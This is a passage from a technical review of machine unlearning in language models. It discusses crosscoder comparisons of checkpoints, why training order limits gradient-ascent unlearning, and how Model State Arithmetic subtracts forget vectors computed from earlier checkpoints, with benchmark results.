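| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
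| Multi-word nouns, especially in science | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relied at first on features for particular words and word pieces, and later more on features for grammatical categories. BLOOM, a multilingual model, began with separate features for each language and later merged some of them. By the end, languages written in the Latin script shared more features with one another than with Hindi or Arabic. Two checkpoints with the same test score can therefore reach their answers in different ways, and a model's representations may still be changing after its score stops rising.

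RelIE shows only roughly when a feature started to matter, since a feature with a score of 0.99 at 286 billion tokens could have started to matter at any point after 4 billion. The score is also a share, so a feature whose effects are tiny at every checkpoint can still score 0.99 at one of them. Bayazit and colleagues therefore focus on the features with the largest effects. The formula also ignores the sign of an effect, so some of these features may push the model toward the wrong verb.

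### Knowledge circuits

Most of these results concern grammar, but Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge*, studied facts. They invented people, each with a birth date, city, major, university and employer, and continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on biographies of these people. The largest of these models has 1.3 billion parameters.

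At successive checkpoints, they looked for the model's knowledge circuit, the set of connections between its components that matter most for recalling these facts. They kept enough connections to preserve over 70% of the full model's performance, from 8,000 in GPT-2 Small to 50,000 in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. They then measured how evenly importance was spread across the connections. If P(e) is connection e's share of the total importance, the entropy of the circuit is

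H = −Σ P(e) · log P(e)

With four equally important connections, H is 1.39. If one of them has 85% of the importance and the others have 5% each, H is 0.59.

Entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown began after seven passes through the data in GPT-2 Small, four in GPT-2 Medium and one in the other two models. Ou and colleagues call the earlier period "formation", when training determines which connections the model uses, and the later period "optimization", when the connections stay mostly the same but work better.

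To test this in GPT-2 Small, they took the circuits from four checkpoints and measured how well each performed with the weights from every stage of training. All four circuits improved during optimization and none during formation, but the circuits from after the change ended up performing 54% better on average than those from before it. Components in the middle and later layers first learned to extract a fact about a person, and the earlier layers then built up richer information about that person.

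A checkpoint that still recalls a fact badly might therefore already have part of what it needs to recall it. But Ou and colleagues trained finished models repeatedly on a small set of biographies, so a model trained from scratch on web text may not go through the same two phases.

### How a crosscoder can make a checkpoint look ignorant

The penalty in the crosscoder's loss can hide a feature that an early checkpoint has. Suppose a feature contributes 2 units to the later checkpoint's activations and 0.4 to the earlier one's, with λ equal to 1 and Lindsey and colleagues' version of Ω. Keeping the earlier contribution adds 0.4 to the penalty, while dropping it adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the error. Setting the earlier decoder norm to zero therefore lowers the loss, and the feature then appears to be new in the later checkpoint.

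*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found this error when comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It also found a related error, in which the crosscoder rebuilds a shared concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most of them were not. A different training rule, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalizing decoder norms, largely fixed the problem.

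Bayazit and colleagues used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticize. RelIE does not avoid the problem, because a feature with a decoder norm of zero at some checkpoint also has no measured effect there. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large contributions, but it still discourages small ones. They did check their decoder norms against linear probes, which were generally better at detecting a feature at checkpoints where its norm was high. The average correlation between probe error and decoder norm was −0.87.

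A crosscoder can also split one feature into several. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to repeated text, each active in a different part of training. Someone who looked at only one would conclude that the model had gained an ability and then lost it. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, warns that splitting and shrinkage can both make a feature look more specific to one condition than it is.

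The crosscoder's dictionary leaves out other differences. Minder and colleagues closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full responses by adding all the crosscoder's features for the chat model to the base model's activations. Adding instead the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap. Real differences can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on a lot of text and respond to several unrelated things.

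Hazardous facts are especially difficult because they are rare. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 400 million tokens, and Ge and colleagues trained theirs on 800 million. If a laboratory method came up once in every 100 million tokens, it would appear four times in the first dataset and eight times in the second, which is probably too few for a crosscoder to learn a separate feature for it. Researchers could train crosscoders on more biology text, but none of these studies did so or looked for hazardous knowledge.

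### Similar geometry and different knowledge

Even if two checkpoints represented every concept along the same directions, they might not have learned the same facts. Both could have features for a virus and a reagent, while only one had learned that a method for growing the virus requires the reagent. This link could be in the weights of later layers and affect the activations only when a prompt requires it, so the two checkpoints' activations would look almost identical on ordinary text.

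A good match also doesn't guarantee that a change to one model will work in another. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fitted linear maps between the activations of different models. Some of the directions it transferred make a model answer in another language, and these worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for detecting a concept (probes) with directions for changing a model's behaviour (steering directions). After transfer between model families, probes kept most of their accuracy, but steering directions lost more of their effect in most pairs.

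Checkpoints from a single run are more closely related than the models in these studies, so directions probably transfer between them more easily. But unlearning has to change what the final model does. Even if researchers can read the same information from both checkpoints, they still have to make the change in the final model and test whether it removes the target knowledge and leaves the rest intact.

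## Why might unlearning need to know the order of training?

A developer who wants to remove documents from a model can give an unlearning method the finished weights and the documents. Neither shows when the model trained on those documents or what it trained on afterwards. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that without this information, the unlearning methods that use the least compute cannot reliably reproduce the result of retraining without the documents.

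### Retrain equivalence and local unlearning

Retrain equivalence is a version of approximate unlearning that compares the predictions of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model. Yu and colleagues measure the distance between the two on m test inputs:

d = (1/m) Σ ‖unlearned model's prediction on xᵢ − retrained model's prediction on xᵢ‖²

Retrain equivalence holds if d is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.

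An unlearning method is local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights raises the error fastest. Local methods need little compute because the amount depends on the size of the forget set and not on the rest of the training data. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step and moves the weights to raise the error on the forget set. In *Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO), Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) modified gradient ascent to take smaller steps on examples that the model has already unlearned, which they identify by comparing the model with a copy from before unlearning. A later variant, SimNPO, does not use the copy.

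### The same data in opposite orders

Yu and colleagues prove their theorem for linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. The model has so many weights that different settings can fit the data equally well. It trains on two datasets, A and B, one after the other. Each stage chooses the weights θ that minimize

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

Here X holds the inputs, y the right answers and θ_prev the weights from the previous stage. The first term fits the current dataset, and the second penalizes moving far from the previous weights, with strength μ. This is a form of ridge regression. Two models start with all weights at zero. One trains on A and then B, and the other trains on B and then A.

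A made-up case with a single weight shows why the order matters. Datasets A and B each have one example with input 1, but the answer is 1 in A and 0 in B. If μ is 1, each stage moves the weight halfway from its previous value to the answer.

| Order | Start | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the developer wants the model to forget A, the retrained model trains only on B and ends at 0. Both models therefore have 0 as their target, but they start at different distances from it.

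### How gradient ascent widens the gap

Suppose the forget set has k examples, with inputs X_U and answers y_U, and the step size is η. One step of gradient ascent on the squared error is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + (2η/k) X_Uᵀ(X_U θₜ₋₁ − y_U)

Now write this for both models and subtract one from the other. The term with y_U is the same in both, so it cancels. If Δ is the difference between the two models' weights,

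Δₜ = (I + M) Δₜ₋₁, and therefore Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) X_UᵀX_U

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The difference is the sum of two parts, one in the span of the forget data (the directions that combinations of the forget inputs can produce) and one at right angles to that span. M turns the part at right angles into zero, so gradient ascent never changes it. The part in the span grows exponentially, because M is positive in every direction there.

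Yu and colleagues prove that if the data come from continuous random distributions, the two models almost certainly start out different within the span. They also prove that a large enough test set will reveal the difference in the models' predictions.

If the model has one weight, the only forget example has input 1 and the step size is 0.1, then M is 0.2 and the gap grows by 20% each step. A gap that starts at 0.01 grows as follows.

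| Steps | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.38 | 14.7 |

After 20 steps, the models are about 0.38 apart, so at least one of them must be 0.19 or more from the retrained model, wherever that is. More generally, if the squared distance between two models is more than 4ε, they cannot both be within a squared distance of ε of the same target.

Stopping gradient ascent early helps, but the best stopping point depends on the order of training. In the example with A and B, gradient ascent on A brings the first model closest to the target of 0 after two steps, moving it from 0.25 to −0.08. The second model starts at 0.5 and comes closest after four steps, at −0.04. With many weights, if the two models differ outside the span of the forget data, at most one of them can ever reach the retrained model's weights, no matter when the ascent stops.

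### Four orders of four fine-tuning stages

To find out whether the order matters in real language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models: Llama models with 1, 8 and 13 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion. Each went through four stages:

- 4,000 examples of following instructions
- 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors
- 8,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions
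- 4,500 refusals to answer unsafe questions

The refusals were the forget set, and they came first, second, third or last in training, while the other three stages kept the same order. This is a good design because all four versions of a model have the same retrained target. The researchers unlearned the refusals from each of the 20 resulting models with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO.

They measured forgetting as the fall in the average log probability of the refusal phrase and 20 paraphrases of it. These are some of the results after one pass of gradient ascent through the forget set.

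| Position of the refusals | Forgetting, Llama 8B | Forgetting, Qwen 14B | Change in maths accuracy, Llama 13B | Change in maths accuracy, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.85 | 0.12 | +12.1 points | +5.9 points |
| Second | 7.20 | 1.37 | +19.3 points | −7.5 points |
| Third | 8.22 | 2.70 | +18.7 points | −22.5 points |
| Last | 2.92 | −0.86 | +36.2 points | +0.7 points |

On average, unlearning made the refusals about 2.8 million times less likely in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned them first, but only about 19 times less likely in the one that had learned them last. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned them last, unlearning made the refusals more than twice as likely.

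The change in mathematics accuracy varied between orders by 24 points for Llama 13B and 28 points for Qwen 14B, but by only 12 points for Llama 8B. Yu and colleagues describe the changes as losses, although their scoring counts higher as better, so the signs in the table are uncertain, but this does not affect the size of the spread.

The spread is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows changes in accuracy, not final accuracies, and models that start at different accuracies have to change by different amounts to reach the same target. The log probabilities recorded during unlearning are more convincing. For both Llama 1B and Llama 8B, two versions that made nearly identical predictions before unlearning diverged during it.

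Yu and colleagues' results suggest that one procedure will not bring all four versions to the same target, but they did not compare the unlearned models with a retrained one, so we can't tell how far any version missed it. They repeated runs with different random seeds only for the smallest models. With Qwen 1.5B, results for the same training order were close together for the first few steps and then spread out, so chance also has a growing effect as unlearning continues.

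### Slower forgetting of what the model learned last

The models usually forgot the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. They report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their published scores show two, both for Qwen models with SimNPO. The effect also appeared with a different learning rate schedule. In further tests with NPO, it held at every learning rate for Qwen 1.5B but only at the larger rates for the Llama model.

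The earlier positions showed no steady trend. Under gradient ascent, Llama 8B forgot the refusals fastest when it had learned them first, while Qwen 14B forgot them fastest when it had learned them third. A developer therefore can't assume that older material is easier to remove.

One possible cause is that each training stage ends with a low learning rate, which may leave the model especially well fitted to whatever it learned last. Unlearning by gradient ascent would then start slowly, because under log loss the push on an answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. An answer with a probability of 99% gets a tenth of the push of one with 90%. This can't be the whole explanation, since models with nearly identical starting predictions also diverged.

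The effect may not hold for other kinds of unlearning. *Form and Function* (2026) finds that recent data are easier to remove when the aim is to correct both the weights and the optimizer's stored state, because the data have had less time to influence that state.

Training order can also affect whether unlearning an answer extends to paraphrases of it. In a small experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Yu and colleagues used 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. They trained the model on the three kinds of response in all six possible orders, then unlearned one of the compliant wordings. Both wordings became less likely in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first. In the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely.

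### What the theorem does not cover

The exponential growth depends on the squared error, whose gradient grows as the prediction gets worse. Under log loss the gradient is bounded, and Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that gradient ascent makes the model diverge at a roughly constant speed. NPO makes it diverge far more slowly. The experiments are therefore evidence that order matters in language models, but the theorem does not predict how fast models trained in different orders separate.

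It also applies only to training in distinct stages, and pretraining on shuffled data has no such stages. Yu and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and they trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, so it is unclear how much the order would matter for biology that a model learned throughout pretraining.

The theorem also covers only path-oblivious methods, which ignore the training history. Someone unlearning a model downloaded from another company may have to use such a method, but the original developer knows the order of the stages and may have kept checkpoints. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, prepare for unlearning during training, or rely on certified procedures with stronger assumptions or more access. They conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: locality, retrain equivalence, and independence from the order of training.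 Model State Arithmetic, by Rezaei and colleagues, and the certified method in *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) both use an old checkpoint, so neither is path-oblivious.

Knowing the order would not fix gradient ascent in every case. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) point out that if the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should do about as well on it as on any new data. With 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. Gradient ascent lowers performance on the forget set anyway, so it can move the model away from the retrained one. In one of their logistic regression examples, leaving the model unchanged works better than combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the rest.

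### How much history is enough?

The theorem gives a reason to consult the training history, but it does not show that a saved checkpoint contains enough of it. In the one-weight example, suppose the developer saved a checkpoint after every stage and wants to forget A. If A came last, the checkpoint from just before it is exactly the retrained model. But if A came first, that checkpoint is the untrained model, and the developer would have to train on B again.

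The checkpoint from just after A is also useful, but only in combination with other information. The equations for the two stages give

θ_AB − θ_B = μ_B (X_BᵀX_B + μ_B I)⁻¹ θ_A

The left side is what A still contributes to the finished model. On the right, θ_A is the saved checkpoint, and the matrix in front of it describes how training on B changed A's contribution. In the example, A moved the weight by 0.5 and B halved that to 0.25. Subtracting the full 0.5 from the finished model would give −0.25, which is as far below the target as the model was above it. The correct amount to subtract depends on X_B, which belongs to the retain set.

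*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) shows how extra information can help in the same kind of staged training. It defines the target as the model produced by training on the remaining tasks in their original order, and proves guarantees for two methods. The first stores almost nothing and adds enough random noise to hide the difference between the current model and the target. It can do badly on recent tasks, because later training has had little time to shrink their influence. The second uses second-order information, which describes how the loss curves around the weights. It gets much closer to the target but needs more storage.

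Sometimes the finished model lacks the information that unlearning needs. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives the example of a learner that stores only the smallest positive example. It stores 3 whether it was trained on 3, 5 and 9 or on 3, 8 and 9. After 3 is deleted, it should store 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but a method that has only the model and the forget set cannot determine which. If 3 came first in training, no checkpoint would contain the 5 or the 8 either.

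Radić and colleagues also calculate how much a model would have to store to avoid this problem. For one distribution of datasets with 1,000 examples drawn from a million possible values, the ordinary learner stores about 10 bits of information about its data, while near-exact unlearning of up to 100 examples would require about 1,000. They leave open what form the extra information should take and whether large neural networks already memorize enough of it.

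A language model's activations contain some information about the order of training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts about renamed people, one set after another. A linear probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the probe had not been trained on. After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63% (chance is 50%). A similar probe might help someone without training records judge whether a model learned the forget set recently, but it would not recover the earlier weights or the effect of later training on them.

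## Can the effect of training data be subtracted using an earlier checkpoint?

Training data affects a model's final weights, but later training alters that effect, and the weights don't store it separately. Model State Arithmetic, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, estimates the effect by training an old checkpoint on the data to be removed, called the forget set, then subtracts the estimate from the final model. The developer needs a copy of the forget set and a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it. The method takes far less computation than retraining because the amount grows with the size of the forget set rather than the whole training set.

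### Forget vectors and retain vectors

Let θ₀ be the weights of the old checkpoint and θ_D the weights of the final model. The method has three steps.

1. Fine-tune the checkpoint on the forget set, which gives new weights θ₁.
2. Calculate the forget vector, θ_f = θ₁ − θ₀.
3. Subtract a scaled copy of it from the final model:

θ_unlearned = θ_D − α · θ_f

The number α sets how much to subtract. If the developer also has some of the retain set, they can fine-tune the same checkpoint on a sample of it, which gives weights θ₂. The retain vector is θ_r = θ₂ − θ₀, and the formula becomes

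θ_unlearned = θ_D − α · θ_f + β · θ_r

Adding the retain vector can repair damage from the subtraction. For example, if both sets consist of questions and answers, the forget vector includes some of what the model learned about answering questions, and adding the retain vector restores it. To limit computation, Rezaei and colleagues usually make the retain sample the same size as the forget set.

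Here is a made-up model with only two weights, with α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (θ₀) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Checkpoint after training on the forget set (θ₁) | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Forget vector | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Checkpoint after training on the retain sample (θ₂) | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Retain vector | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Final model (θ_D) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Final model minus the forget vector | 1.6 | 3.1 |
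| The same, plus half the retain vector | 1.65 | 3.25 |

Suppose a retrained model would have weights of 1.7 and 3.2. The final model starts 0.36 away from it. Subtracting the forget vector reduces the distance to 0.14, and adding half the retain vector reduces it to 0.07.

The right α depends on how much of the effect survived later training. In a real network, later training shrinks some parts of the effect more than others, so a single α can't be right for all of them.

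Rezaei and colleagues chose α and β by trying up to 25 combinations and keeping the one that did best on a small share of the test questions. In one benchmark, the selection score depended partly on how closely the answers matched a retrained model's. They tuned the competing methods the same way, so the comparison is reasonable. But a developer who needs this method has no retrained model to tune against, and might choose worse values.

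### Task vectors computed from the final model

The forget vector is a kind of task vector, which is the change in a model's weights from training on a particular task. Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2022 that subtracting a task vector could remove an ability. The version that Rezaei and colleagues use for comparison requires no earlier checkpoint, because it fine-tunes the final model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights.

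The final model has already learned the forget set. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the new change therefore mixes with the model's existing knowledge and gives a noisy estimate of what the documents contributed. The estimate is probably also noisy because the model has little left to learn from them. Training with log loss barely changes the probability of an answer when it is already near 100%, so most of the final model's change may have little to do with the facts in the forget set.

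*Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) also starts from a model that lacks the target data. It fine-tunes this base model on private recordings alone and subtracts the resulting change from the deployed model, which was trained on both private and other data.

### Earlier methods that subtract updates

Developers could avoid estimating the effect if they had recorded it during training. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed keeping a list of which examples were in each batch and saving the weight update from each batch that might later need removing. To forget an example, the developer subtracts the updates from every batch that contained it:

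θ_unlearned = θ_final − Σ (updates from the affected batches)

Subtracting an update isn't the same as retraining without the data. If a model trains on three batches and the developer subtracts the second update, the third update remains, even though it would have been different without the second batch. The subtraction also removes what the model learned from the other examples in each affected batch. Graves and colleagues found that the method works well on small image classifiers when few batches are affected, and that the model needs some extra fine-tuning when there are more.

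The method does not suit large language models. Saving every update to O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight would take about 1.6 petabytes, compared with 1.4 terabytes for the pretraining checkpoints. Nearly every batch also contained documents flagged by the biology blocklist, so subtracting the updates from those batches would undo almost the whole run.

A different approach is to calculate what an example contributed from the weights before training. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, expanded the usual training procedure into two parts:

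w_t ≈ w₀ − η · Σ g_i(w₀) + corrections

Here w₀ is the starting weights, w_t is the weights after t steps, η is the learning rate and g_i(w₀) is the gradient on batch i, calculated at the starting weights. The order of the batches makes no difference to the sum, so an example's contribution to it is easy to find and reverse. If the model made m passes through the data in batches of b examples, the developer adds

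(η · m / b) · (gradient on the example at w₀)

to the final weights. The corrections depend on the order and on how the examples interact. With one example per batch, removing a single example from the corrections would cost about as much as training again, so the method leaves them alone. Thudi and colleagues estimate the resulting error as

e = η² · (‖w_t − w₀‖ / t) · σ · (t² − t) / 2

where σ measures how sharply the loss curves. If the weights end up the same distance from where they started, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the error. In one image classifier, this estimate rose as training continued, and so did the actual distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. The correlation was 0.93 in one experiment and 0.97 in another.

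Thudi and colleagues reduced the error by penalizing large changes to the weights during training. In a text classifier, one setting of the penalty cut the distance to the retrained model from 4.35 to 0.57, with almost no change in accuracy. This only helps developers who plan for unlearning before training. Model State Arithmetic needs no such preparation. It replaces the single gradient with several passes of fine-tuning, but still does not account for how later training changed the effect of the forget set. The analysis by Thudi and colleagues therefore gives reason to expect worse results from checkpoints further from the final model.

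### Repairing facts that false documents damaged

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks. RESTOR trains a model on false information about well-known entities, which makes it lose some of what it knew about them. Unlearning should restore that knowledge, and the score is accuracy on 1,051 questions. Refusing to answer scores zero, so methods that only suppress the false information do poorly.

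| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| After training on the false documents | 44.31% | 37.60% |
| Model State Arithmetic, checkpoint just before exposure | 63.95% | 47.80% |
| Model State Arithmetic, oldest checkpoint tested | 59.40% | 45.67% |
| NPO | 48.45% | 34.73% |
| Task vector from the final model | 44.50% | 38.47% |
| RMU | 41.47% | 36.00% |
| Model that never trained on the false documents | 64.80% | 49.76% |

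Zhang and colleagues developed NPO, a milder form of gradient ascent. RMU, from Li and colleagues' paper on WMDP, disrupts the model's activations on the forget set. Using the checkpoint from just before exposure, Model State Arithmetic recovered 96% of the accuracy Llama had lost, compared with 20% for NPO and 1% for the task vector.

The 96% is less impressive than it looks because the false documents were the last thing the model trained on, and all of them were in the forget set. Fine-tuning the preceding checkpoint on them nearly repeats that last stage of training, so subtracting the change nearly rebuilds the checkpoint. That checkpoint is the ideal model here, and loading it would have scored 64.80%.

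The older checkpoints are a better test because subtracting their forget vectors can't simply reproduce the ideal model. For Llama, the older checkpoint was the base model before instruction tuning, and using it still recovered 74% of the loss. For OLMo, using a checkpoint from 500 billion tokens into a run of roughly 4 trillion recovered 66%. Rezaei and colleagues think this works because false claims change the weights in a distinctive way, even in a model that is far from fully trained.

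### Forgetting fictitious authors

TOFU is a harder test because the model has to forget only part of what it learned in one training stage. The model trains on 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. In the main experiments, it then has to forget 20 of the authors, who account for 400 pairs, and remember the rest.

Rezaei and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers. For each question, GPT-4o chose the candidate closest in meaning to the unlearned model's answer. The candidates were the true answer, the retrained model's answer and several wrong answers. This gives three scores:

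- Forgetting is the share of questions about forgotten authors for which GPT-4o did not choose the true answer.
- Recovery is the share of those questions for which it chose the retrained model's answer.
- Retention is the share of questions about the other authors for which it chose either the true answer or the retrained model's answer.

They checked 200 of GPT-4o's choices by hand and agreed with 96% of them. The table gives results for OLMo-2-7B and labels each checkpoint by the number of tokens it had been trained on.

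| | Forgetting | Recovery | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Checkpoint at 500 billion | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Checkpoint at 2,207 billion | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Checkpoint at 3,691 billion | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Checkpoint at 3,859 billion | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Last checkpoint before exposure | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| NPO | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
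| Task vector from the final model | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |

RMU has the best forgetting and retention scores but by far the worst recovery. This may be because it often makes the model refuse questions about the forgotten authors. Rezaei and colleagues give an example involving Moshe Ben-David, an invented author in TOFU who was born in Tel Aviv on 25 May 1930. When asked to name the author born there on that date, the retrained model, which has never seen Ben-David, guesses Yehuda Amichai, a real poet. The model unlearned with Model State Arithmetic gives the same wrong answer. A refusal would also count as forgetting, since it isn't the true answer, but not as recovery, since it doesn't match the retrained model's answer.

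The better method therefore depends on the aim. RMU is the better choice for a developer who only wants the model to stop giving the answers, and it damaged the model's knowledge of the other authors less. Model State Arithmetic comes closer to the behaviour of a model that never saw the data, but even its best result reduced retention from 0.94 to 0.85.

A recovery score of 0.45 is also hard to interpret. The retrained model scores 0.99, but only because the test compares it with its own answers. A second retrained model with a different random seed would probably make different guesses about invented people and score well below 0.99. The results include only one retrained model for each setting, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.45 and 0.99 is due to failed unlearning.

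The three latest checkpoints gave almost the same results. With about 340 test questions about the forgotten authors, a recovery score has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so the differences between 0.42, 0.44 and 0.45 mean little. A developer could apparently use a checkpoint from roughly 300 billion tokens before exposure without getting worse results. The checkpoint at 500 billion tokens is clearly worse, especially on retention, which fell to 0.64.

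Results with Llama-3.1-8B were similar. The task vector from the final model scored almost as high for forgetting as the forget vector from the base model (0.80 against 0.82), but much lower for retention (0.51 against 0.92). The base-model vector's advantage disappeared in a test of forgetting just two authors with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The task vector scored 0.62 for forgetting, 0.40 for recovery and 0.94 for retention, and the forget vector from the base model scored 0.65, 0.38 and 0.97. Two authors account for only about 40 questions, so this test would not show a moderate difference. Still, many real deletion requests are small, and this test is the closest the experiments come to one.

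### Forgetting books

For MUSE-Books, the model trains on 29 books and then has to forget four of them. One test is a membership inference attack called Min-K%, which predicts whether a passage was in the training data. It uses the tokens in the passage that the model gives the lowest probability, because a passage the model trained on tends to have fewer very improbable tokens. A score of 1 means the attack always separates the forgotten books from unseen text, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. The right target is the retrained model's score, which was 0.45 for OLMo-2-7B.

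| | Attack score | Distance from the retrained model | Knowledge of the retained books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Checkpoint at 500 billion | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Checkpoint at 2,207 billion | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Checkpoint at 3,691 billion | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Checkpoint at 3,859 billion | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Last checkpoint before exposure | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
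| NPO | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Retrained model | 0.45 | 0 | 0.67 |

Rezaei and colleagues count any attack score below the retrained model's as a full success. The checkpoint at 2,207 billion tokens does perfectly by that rule, but its score of 0.04 indicates too much unlearning. The forgotten books are far less predictable to the model than unseen text is. An attacker who knew this could reverse the attack's predictions and be right almost every time.

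Only the last checkpoint before exposure gave a result closer to the retrained model than RMU did, and the difference was small. Using either of the two oldest checkpoints also removed much of the model's knowledge of the retained books. Model State Arithmetic did much better on Llama-3.1-8B. Its attack score there was 0.52, compared with 0.51 for the retrained model, 0.74 for RMU and 1.00 for NPO.

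### Checkpoints from after exposure

If the method works because the checkpoint hasn't learned the forget set, a checkpoint saved after the model has seen that data should do worse. To test this, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. They computed forget vectors from three checkpoints: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the model after training on TOFU but before the web text.

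| Checkpoint used | Forgetting | Recovery | Retention | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Base model | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After TOFU | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. A value below 0.05 means that the test detects a difference. It easily detected one with the checkpoint from after TOFU, but not with either of the earlier two. Rezaei and colleagues warn that this measure is very sensitive, and the differences in the other scores are smaller. Even so, this result is the best evidence for the idea behind the method. The checkpoint from after TOFU is the closest of the three to the final model, so it should have done best if closeness were all that mattered.

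A further experiment repeated the exposure. The model trained on TOFU, then the web text, then TOFU again.

| Checkpoint used | Forgetting | Recovery | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| After the first round of TOFU | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| After the web text | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Final model | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

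The two checkpoints from before the first exposure did best overall. A checkpoint from just before the latest exposure is therefore not enough if the model had already trained on the same material. This seriously limits the method in pretraining, where copies of a document can appear anywhere in the run.

Rezaei and colleagues tried using an earlier checkpoint with five other unlearning algorithms, and the results generally got worse. They ran each algorithm on the checkpoint, recorded how the weights changed and applied a scaled version of that change to the final model. NPO's retention, for example, fell from 0.92 to 0.53 with the base model and to 0.71 with the instruction-tuned one. This is probably because these algorithms push a model away from what it has learned. A checkpoint that never learned the forget set has nothing to be pushed away from, so most of the change would be damage.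 Model State Arithmetic instead trains the checkpoint on the forget set and applies the reverse of the resulting weight change to the final model.

### Limits for pretraining data and hazardous subjects

In every experiment, the model was trained on the forget set only after pretraining, either in fine-tuning or in a short extra stage of training, so the developer knew exactly when exposure happened and had a suitable checkpoint. The longest training after exposure was on 20 million tokens of web text, about 0.0005% of the 4 trillion that OLMo-2-7B trained on. If a document appears halfway through pretraining, trillions of tokens may follow it, and nobody has shown that a forget vector still works after that much training. Thudi and colleagues' analysis suggests that it would work less well.

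The experiments also aimed to remove documents rather than a subject, and the MUSE-Books results show how much these aims can differ. The retrained model answered questions about the four target books roughly as well as the model that had trained on them, so Rezaei and colleagues left that score out. They acknowledge that the books may overlap with the pretraining data. If so, the "pre-exposure" checkpoints had already learned some of the content, and removing the later copies would not remove it.

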